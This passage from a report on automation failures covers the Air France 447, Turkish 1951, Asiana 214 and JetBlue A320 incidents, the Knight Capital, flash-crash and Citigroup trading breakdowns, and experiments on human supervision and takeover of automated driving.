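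Even without speed readings, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely until the ice cleared if the copilots had kept the nose and thrust close to their cruise settings. The BEA found that the crew never connected what was happening with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. All three pilots had practised that procedure in a simulator during the previous training season, but the two copilots had not practised it, or flying by hand, at high altitude.

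### Why the stall warning stopped

The A330 measures its angle of attack with small vanes that turn in the airflow. The vanes are unreliable in very slow air, so to prevent false alarms the software treated their readings as invalid whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. This switched off the stall warning. By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. The air was meeting it from below at more than 40 degrees, so the forward-facing Pitot probes registered very little speed, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was in a deep stall.

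About half a minute later the copilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the stall warning sounded again. A pilot who didn't know the 60-knot rule could easily conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

It is uncertain whether the copilot drew that conclusion. The pilots never referred to the warning, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and it had already sounded for 54 seconds before it first stopped. The rule may therefore help explain why they did not recover, but not why they failed to react at the start. The cockpit also did not display the angle of attack, which would have shown the stall directly. FLYING reported that the BEA recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low speeds and improving simulators and training.

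### Turkish Airlines 1951

The Turkish Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 737-800, crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board traced the events that led to the crash in *Crashed During Approach* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. At about 1,950 feet, the left-hand one suddenly read minus 8 feet. The autothrottle took its height from that altimeter, so it switched to the mode for the last moments before touchdown and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was working, and kept following the normal descent path, raising the nose to stay on it as the aircraft slowed. As with MCAS a decade later, one wrong sensor reading triggered an automatic action even though the aircraft also had a correct reading.

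The error was harder to notice because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal descent path. The crew needed to lose height and speed, so idle engines seemed appropriate. The first officer was still in training on the airline's routes, and the crew were finishing the landing checklist late. At about 460 feet the stick shaker warned of a stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back to idle as the captain took over. By the time the crew applied full power, the aircraft was too low to recover.

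The same altimeter fault had occurred on two of the aircraft's previous eight flights, and the pilots had landed safely. Other airlines had also had trouble with these altimeters for years. Boeing and the FAA knew that the faults could affect other systems, but they did not classify them as a safety threat because they expected crews to notice and intervene. Turkish Airlines treated the problem as a maintenance matter and did not warn its pilots. Many pilots who encountered the fault never reported it. The safe landings made the fault look harmless, although each one had depended on the crew noticing the problem in time.

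### Asiana 214

An Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, in clear weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying, an experienced captain, was training on the 777 with an instructor beside him.

The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot selected an automatic mode that made it start climbing towards an altitude set earlier. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a state called "hold". In hold, the motors that move the throttles disengage, and thrust stays where the pilot has left it. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the case, explains that Boeing designed hold to let pilots adjust thrust temporarily without disconnecting the autothrottle. In most other states, the 777's autothrottle would have added power when the speed fell too low. In hold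 it did not, and the aircraft slowed to 103 knots, 34 below its target.

The NTSB concluded that the crew probably caused the crash by mismanaging the descent, unintentionally deactivating the automatic speed control, not monitoring airspeed and abandoning the landing too late. The first contributing factor was the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The board also said the trainee captain lacked training in landing by hand and his instructor supervised him poorly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014).

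Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, reported that he also told designers to go beyond reliability by "minimizing surprises and uncertainties". The board recommended more manual flying for Asiana's pilots, a better low-energy alert and a review of the 777's automatic flight system.

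Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it in hold mode. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. Asiana also said the low-speed alert came too late for the crew to recover, AIN (2014) reported. Airlines had flown 777s with automatic throttles for 18 years, which is some evidence that pilots could manage the design. But years of safe landings had also made the 737's altimeter faults look acceptable.

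### What the recorders show about the crews' understanding

Flight data recorders record what the aircraft did and how the pilots moved the controls, and voice recorders record what they said. Neither records where a pilot was looking, unlike Uber's camera, which recorded where Vasquez was looking in Tempe. On the Air France flight, the data recorder stored the speeds shown on the left-hand display and the standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying. Investigators therefore had to partly reconstruct what he saw during the first minute.

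Investigators can also only infer why he pulled the nose up. He may have been responding to the false drop in altitude, or he may have feared flying too fast, which pilots' training presented as a serious danger. He may also have followed the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering. The bars disappeared with the speed readings and came back automatically once two speeds agreed. They were then set to maintain the current vertical speed, so during the climb they could have guided him to keep climbing. Investigators can calculate what the bars would have shown, but they cannot determine whether he followed them.

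The voice recording is better evidence of what the crew recognised. Within 11 seconds of the disconnection, the other copilot had said the speeds were lost, and he soon told his colleague to descend. After two minutes, one copilot said "I have no more displays" and the other said they had "no valid indications". They had clearly lost confidence in their instruments. Their silence about the stall warning is harder to interpret, because people under stress may not hear an alarm, may disbelieve it, or may be too busy to mention it. The BEA set up a group that included pilots, a doctor and a cognitive science specialist to interpret the evidence.

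All three pilots in the Turkish cockpit died. The captain's remark about the radio altimeter during the approach shows that he knew something was wrong with it, but not whether he knew that the autothrottle depended on it. Asiana's pilots survived, and investigators could interview them. The airline said the pilots had reasonably believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough. The recorded data fit this explanation, since the throttles stayed at idle while the speed fell, but it was also the explanation most favourable to the pilots and the airline.

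### Whether poor piloting explains the crashes

There is a strong case against the crews, which holds that automation only exposed pilots who could not do their job. Watching airspeed is one of a pilot's most basic duties, and the Turkish and Asiana pilots had a correct speed in front of them throughout. The Air France speed displays agreed again about a minute after the disconnection, while the aircraft was still near its highest point. All three aircraft could still fly. The Turkish and Asiana crews should have abandoned their landing approaches earlier, and other A330 crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and continued safely.

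But each cockpit held at least two trained pilots, and the Turkish and Asiana crews had another pilot watching from behind. Individual incompetence is a less convincing explanation when everyone in a cockpit misses the same thing, although investigators mostly study flights where nobody noticed in time. Companies and regulators also knew about the underlying problems before the crashes. Airbus had known of trouble with the Air France plane's type of Pitot probe since at least 2002, according to an AP investigation recalled in LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*. The European regulator, EASA, had studied the icing and decided not to require replacement of the probes. AVweb reports that work to modify them began on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

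The crews' mistakes help to explain why these flights crashed and others did not, but not why airlines kept sending crews into the same situations unprepared. More practice at manual flying might have helped all three crews, but it would not have corrected the altimeter or taught the Asiana captain what hold mode did.

French courts have disagreed about how to treat this kind of evidence. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter because it could not be certain that their mistakes had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies, calling them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000,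 which Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) equated to a few minutes of revenue. Both said they would appeal to France's highest court, which would consider points of law more than what happened in the cockpit.

The appeal court was right to examine the causal chain, because the companies had time to act on known problems, whereas the copilots had under a minute before the continuous stall warning. Its word "solely" is harder to reconcile with the BEA's findings, which list inappropriate control inputs and the failure to recognise the stall among the events that led to the crash.

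### The JetBlue A320 and the fleet-wide fix

In a more recent Airbus incident, the automation caused the upset and then corrected it. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and restored the flight path within four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

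JetBlue identified the source as one of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands into control-surface movements. Airbus then said that one type of ELAC running a software version called L104 was vulnerable to solar flares, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. In the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. On 28 November EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, mostly by returning to the previous software, and the FAA issued a matching order. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, including some 545 in the United States, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. The Belgian space-weather centre SIDC reported that fewer than 100 still needed the fix by 1 December.

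The NTSB's account of the incident, as copied by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), does not name a cause or mention solar radiation. It cites a preliminary Airbus assessment that identified the ELAC software design as "a possible contributing factor". The NTSB had earlier said that the drop probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to another. Visual Approach, an aviation newsletter, found no intense solar radiation on the day of the incident, but found a strong burst two weeks later that caused no known A320 upsets. This counts against a solar flare as the cause, though weaker cosmic radiation is always present at cruising altitude and can also corrupt computer memory. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. They allege that JetBlue already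 knew of a recurring fault, but no court has tested that claim.

The regulators acted 29 days after a single incident in which nobody died, whereas the Pitot probes and radio altimeters had caused problems for years. They could act quickly partly because Airbus had an older software version ready and could describe a catastrophic worst case. Given that risk, it was sensible to act before the NTSB had established the cause, but doing so leaves some doubt about the remedy. If L104 mishandled the switch between computers, removing L104 should prevent a repeat regardless of solar activity, but if the weakness is in the hardware, the older software may only make another upset less likely.

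## Investigations of automated trading breakdowns

Staff at Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop a faulty order router on 1 August 2012, far longer than the Air France copilots, who had under a minute between losing the autopilot and hearing the continuous stall warning. One of the staff's attempted repairs made the router send even more unwanted orders. Knight's failure began inside one firm, as did a mistaken sale by a Citigroup trader in London in May 2022. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour, involved many firms' systems at once, and economists still disagree about its causes.

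Brokers call a customer's full instruction a parent order. For an order to buy 1,000 shares, the router may send out smaller child orders, perhaps ten of 100 shares each. It must count the shares it has bought. If it doesn't count correctly, it may keep buying after the customer has all 1,000 shares, and the broker then owns the extra shares.

### Knight Capital's unused code

Most of what the public knows about Knight's failure comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which reports the investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight's router contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point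 in the router's code so that another application could use it. Nobody tested Power Peg after the move, so nobody discovered that it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. The fault did no harm for seven years because no order switched Power Peg on.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. To take part, Knight wrote code that reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if the new code had replaced Power Peg on every server. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

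Knight received a warning before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously for each parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded the customers' orders as complete but did not pass this information to the router.

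### How fast Knight's losses grew

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Simple averages give an idea of the speed:

- 4 million trades in 2,700 seconds is about 1,500 trades a second.
- 4 million trades for 212 orders is about 19,000 trades for each customer order.
- A loss of $460 million from 45 minutes of trading is about $10 million a minute.

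Knight's final loss depended on the prices at which it could close its unwanted positions, so it did not lose the money at a steady rate. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its own trading had helped move the prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A firm that pushes prices up as it buys and down as it sells is likely to lose money when it has to reverse the trades.

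The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. Knight was adding an average of about $2.5 million of positions a second, and at that rate the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. This is an example of tight coupling, in which one event triggers the next too fast for people to intervene. The limit could have helped only if it had been linked to an automatic stop, which Knight had not done.

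Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the monitoring tool gave no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind during heavy trading. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Knight did have a control that restricted the price of some orders, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened, which included all 212 orders involved in the breakdown.

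### Knight's attempt at a repair

The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Going back to the previous version is often sensible when a fault appears just after an update, but here the previous version contained Power Peg, and orders still carried the flag that activated it. Those seven servers could now malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

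The SEC did not explain why the team chose this repair, but it found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident and had given them no clear rule for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The staff therefore tried to diagnose the problem before stopping it, although they could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong.

The regulator argued that a second check of the installation or a system for monitoring the e-mails could have prevented the losses. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. These claims are plausible, but each measure would have guarded against a particular mistake. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would also have restricted the damage from faults nobody had predicted.

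Knight had an earlier reason to consider such a limit. In October 2011 it ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend with artificial data, and one of its trading desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Its compliance reviews had a similar gap. The first one mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and nobody considered what would happen if the router itself failed.

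Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. This was the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access, according to the SEC (2013). In the same announcement, an SEC official said firms should ask, for each component, "what would happen if the component malfunctions". The order is strong evidence of which controls Knight lacked, but it contains much less about why the firm kept unused code for nine years or whether the exchange's start date put pressure on the people installing the new code.

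### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It trades only on the electronic market of CME, a Chicago exchange group. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in the market.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to keep sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". This account comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

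A seller might use an algorithm that links its orders to trading volume to avoid overwhelming a quiet market. But volume also rises when traders rapidly pass the same contracts among themselves, even if nobody wants to keep them. The algorithm could not distinguish this trading from demand by lasting buyers, so it would sell faster.

On the three previous days, about 2.4 million E-minis changed hands during each 405-minute session, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At 9 percent of that volume, the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. Instead, it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute, roughly five times as fast. Trading was unusually heavy that day, so the sale itself explains only part of the difference.

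High-frequency traders, who use computers to trade many times a second and hold positions only briefly, bought some of the contracts at first. So did long-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis, which had become relatively cheap, and sold shares or a fund that tracked the same index. These trades normally keep prices in line, but on 6 May they also spread the selling from futures to shares.

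By 2:45:28, waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. The algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

### The five-second pause

CME's system had an automatic safeguard against chains of stop orders. Many traders leave stop orders, which trigger a sale when the price falls to a chosen level. In a market with few buyers, one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, the safeguard paused trading before the move could happen. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

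The pause lasted five seconds. CME's Duffy (2010) told the US Senate that trading resumed at an index level of 1,056.75 and that the price rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes. One case is not enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing fits the pause's purpose of letting buyers return before the algorithm and the stop orders could push the price lower.

The pause did not apply to shares, and some kept falling while the futures recovered. Many firms had set their automated systems to stop trading after a large price move so staff could check the data and the risks. This was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped together, some shares had almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

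In its response to the staff report, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits across the share and futures markets. The company owned the market where the pause had worked, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the share markets' faults. The events still support its basic point, because a pause in one market could not protect investors in another that kept trading.

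### The dispute over the official account

Investigators worked much faster than aviation investigators usually do. Staff released preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and their full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The two commissions took no position on the staff's conclusions. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) accepted the account but said "there was no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were becoming scarce before the fund started selling.

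Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted that the fund's sale caused the crash. Their doubts are reasonable if the claim is that a sale of 75,000 contracts must crash the market, because the staff report describes an earlier sale of the same size by the same fund company that did not. The earlier sale combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. This suggests that the speed of the sale and the fragility of the market mattered more than the number of contracts sold.

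Nanex, a market-data company, made the more specific objection that the fund never submitted orders that would trade immediately against waiting buyers. If so, other traders chose to take the contracts the fund offered, which makes it harder to blame the fund for forcing the price down. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that about half its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

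The role of high-frequency traders is harder to settle. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts by their behaviour on the earlier days, then measured how the traders' holdings changed from second to second as prices moved. They found that this relationship was no different during the crash.

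Despite this result, high-frequency traders' normal practice of holding few contracts and selling them quickly may have been harmful that day, even if it was manageable on other days. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 by trading as usual. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. Slower traders who also acted as go-betweens kept their contracts until after the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues note that none of these traders had a formal duty to keep buying.

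The study is also less independent of the official report than its later publication suggests. The report drew partly on an early version of the study, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The study's detailed trading records are still excellent evidence of who bought and sold, but they cannot show what would have happened without the fund's order. The authors do not claim that their comparison of holdings and prices proves a cause.

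Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), suggest instead that arbitrage between markets broke down, so the fund had to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone. INSEAD Knowledge, in a plain-language account of the research, says that prices on different venues stopped matching just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash.

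The official account blames arbitrageurs for spreading the selling, while Menkveld and Yueshen blame the loss of arbitrage. The two explanations could both be right if arbitrageurs first carried selling into shares and then withdrew when prices became too unreliable. But Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and the order of events does not rule out a common cause, such as extreme price swings that both drove away arbitrageurs and made the shares crash.

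### The spoofing case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' home in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. A large false sell order can signal that the price will fall, leading other traders or their programs to lower their own offers. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

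The accusation was surprising partly because CME had looked for misconduct in May 2010. Duffy testified that its staff reviewed a period with more than 3 million system messages and found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. The official report that September did not identify Sarao as a cause.

His plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. He had placed false orders on many other days when no crash occurred. Economists who later reconstructed the E-mini's waiting orders, millisecond by millisecond, thought it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. He may have made a volatile market slightly worse, but the trading records contain much stronger evidence that the fund's sale and the shortage of buyers caused it.

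### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order-entry system had one field for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms.

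A missing price then made the mistake look correct. The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's value, calculated as the number of units times the index price. The data feed that supplied the price was unavailable, so the system used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

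The system responded with 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which displayed only 18 at a time. Some concerned hard blocks, and the rest concerned soft blocks, which traders could override. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list. A warning about the total value might have stood out, but because of the missing data, it said only that the system could not find the total. Another window then showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

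The trader should have noticed that figure. The list of 711 warnings should also have seemed odd, because the correct basket would have averaged only about $166,000 per stock, far below the $50 million at which the system warned about an individual order. But the system let the trader dismiss hundreds of warnings as easily as one. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard-block warnings among the 711. The authority, which supervises the safety of large UK financial firms, criticised Citigroup for mixing the two kinds of warning in one list.

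The FCA gave these rounded figures for what happened to the basket:

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
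| Orders could still trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3 percent of what the trader had entered, before the trader cancelled the basket. Its trading algorithm helped limit the sales by dividing the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent from its previous close within five minutes. The FCA says the fall "coincided" with the sale, which leaves open how much of the fall came from other traders' reactions. Citigroup lost $48 million.

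### Who noticed the Citigroup error

The team that normally watched these orders was on scheduled leave and had handed its work to another desk eight minutes before the error. That desk, which usually monitored clients' trades, received 284 alerts about large orders but did not pass them on. When the market fell, its staff phoned other desks and read news services to find out why. They did not at first connect the fall to the firm's own orders.

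The trader found the mistake at 9:07 by checking a different system, which showed a large and growing negative position instead of the positive one the trader expected. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket order, which stopped at 9:10. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and waited four hours before following up.

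A better limit would have made this monitoring unnecessary. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but London had no such block. The FCA concluded that one would have cancelled the entire order. London's system did suspend trading in a stock after a large price move, but in March 2020 the firm had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic. It did not review the change until after the error two years later.

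The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its systems individually but not how an order travelled through all of them. The regulator had also warned the firm repeatedly about its trading controls. In one incident in May 2018, an exchange rejected a pair of orders to buy and sell the same shares because each was too large. Citigroup's staff resubmitted part of the purchase in time, but noticed the rejected sale only after the exchange's closing auction. The firm lost $2.7 million. The monitoring software had not linked the two orders or ranked its alerts by size.

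The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million after discounts for settling. By the end of May 2022, the firm had fixed most of the weaknesses that its own auditors and risk staff had identified, and it planned to deal with the rest before the end of 2025.

### Failures inside a firm and between firms

Knight and Citigroup could each have prevented most of their losses on their own. Each firm controlled the faulty system and knew, or could have found out, how large a position was reasonable. Regulators could therefore compare what each firm did with what its rules required and identify the missing controls.

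This approach works less well for the flash crash. The fund's algorithm sold at the rate its users had chosen. High-frequency traders kept their positions small, arbitrageurs traded on price differences, and other firms' systems paused when prices looked unreliable. Testing each system separately might have found no defect, because the danger came from how the systems affected one another. No firm could see everyone's positions or stop everyone's trading.

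The distinction has limits. The fund could have chosen an algorithm with a price or time limit, so "working as designed" does not mean that the design was wise. Knight's erroneous trades also gave some other investors worse prices and others better ones. A firm can limit its own orders to keep an internal mistake from reaching the market. An exchange can pause all trading on its own venue, but when the same investors trade on several venues, those venues also need to coordinate.

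### Whether learned models played a part

No official account attributes a breakdown to a model that had learned from data. Citigroup's trading algorithm and Knight's router followed programmed rules, and the mutual fund's algorithm set its sales at a fixed percentage of recent trading volume. The flash crash is the least certain case, because trading firms keep their strategies secret and Kirilenko and colleagues classified the firms by their trades, not their code. Some of those firms may have used models fitted to past prices.

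Like the MCAS case, the Knight and Citigroup failures are therefore mainly evidence about the controls around a system. Better testing of a single model would not solve the further problem seen in the flash crash, because programs can cause harm together even when each does what its owner intended.

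## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Investigators blamed distraction or overreliance on automation for the crashes in Tempe, Mountain View and San Antonio. Experiments can help show whether such inattention is a personal lapse or a predictable effect. Personal carelessness is a good explanation if only a few participants stop watching. But if many do, and the number changes with the machine or the workload, a company could have predicted the lapse and planned for it.

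### Watching for faults

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss faults. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a PC flight simulator. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

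After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine performed at a constant level were substantially worse at spotting its failures than people whose routine varied. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so consistency seems to have mattered as well as quality. People whose routine varied had more reason to keep checking it.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could do the job, but did it badly when other work competed for their attention. This supports the NTSB's criticism of Uber for giving its safety drivers a tablet to use while they watched the road. It is weaker evidence about people who do nothing but watch for hours. Psychologists have found that people detect fewer rare signals as a long watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. It occurs in jobs such as running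 semi-automated trains and looking for cyber intrusions.

The evidence from cars is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. The studies may disagree partly because drivers use their spare attention differently. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of their surroundings than manual drivers.

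Drivers can also respond late even when they have no other task. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers met three developing hazards. With hands-off assistance, they began to steer or brake later than in manual driving and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted early, before the hazard forced them to.

People supervise automation better when they know what to look for. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify situations in which the automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed where they looked as such a situation approached, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable failures. But a designer who can list the predictable failures can also fix many of them or block the system from operating where they occur, which leaves drivers with the unpredictable ones.

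### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment a car requests help, or a hazard appears, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

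Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which is better evidence of cause than comparing results from different laboratories. The table gives the average differences, and those in the last four rows each come from five or fewer experiments.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 |
| Driver using a handheld device | +1.33 |
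| Driver looking at a hands-free task, instead of no task | +0.29 |
| Car requests a takeover, instead of giving no request | −0.58 |
| Second takeover, instead of first | −1.00 |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | +1.19 |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | −0.54 |
| Request uses sound or vibration, instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 |

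Holding a device probably delays drivers so much because they have to put it down and move an arm back to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although older people generally react more slowly in simple tests. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that drivers given longer warnings generally take over more slowly but better. They use some of the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into position. In some experiments with little warning, drivers reacted quickly but braked or swerved dangerously.

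### The distance covered during a takeover

At 70 mph, a common motorway limit, a car covers 31.3 metres a second. Suppose the car keeps its speed until the driver responds, then brakes at 7 m/s², the rate used for the Tempe crash:

- In an average takeover of 2.72 seconds, the car travels 31.3 × 2.72 = 85 metres.
- Braking to a stop takes another 31.3² ÷ 14 = 70 metres, for a total of 155 metres.
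- If the driver is using a handheld device, the extra 1.33 seconds adds 42 metres, for a total of 197 metres.

The driver might be able to steer around the hazard instead of stopping, and the automation might slow the car while waiting. The average also mixes urgent and relaxed situations. For an urgent request with an audible alert, when the driver is looking at a hands-free task, Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicts a response time of 2.15 seconds at Level 3 or above and 1.62 seconds at Level 2. The car travels 67 or 51 metres, respectively, before the driver responds.

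Designers should plan for drivers who are slower than average, because slower drivers are more likely to crash. In conditions where the average takeover time was longer, times also varied more between drivers. According to one earlier review, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and another suggested that ten was adequate. At 70 mph, a car travels 219 metres in seven seconds and 313 metres in ten, so it must detect the problem from a long way off. Zhang and colleagues say that their figures cannot establish a safe minimum. They recommend longer-range sensors and better preparation for drivers, since new kinds of alert may save little time.

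### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

Takeover experiments usually signal the driver to take over, but driver assistance often fails without a signal, so the driver has to realise that the car is not going to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a track in Sweden with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on developing automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag, about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it.

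The researchers changed the instructions and reminders between groups:

| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief request to supervise | None | None, because the car braked itself |
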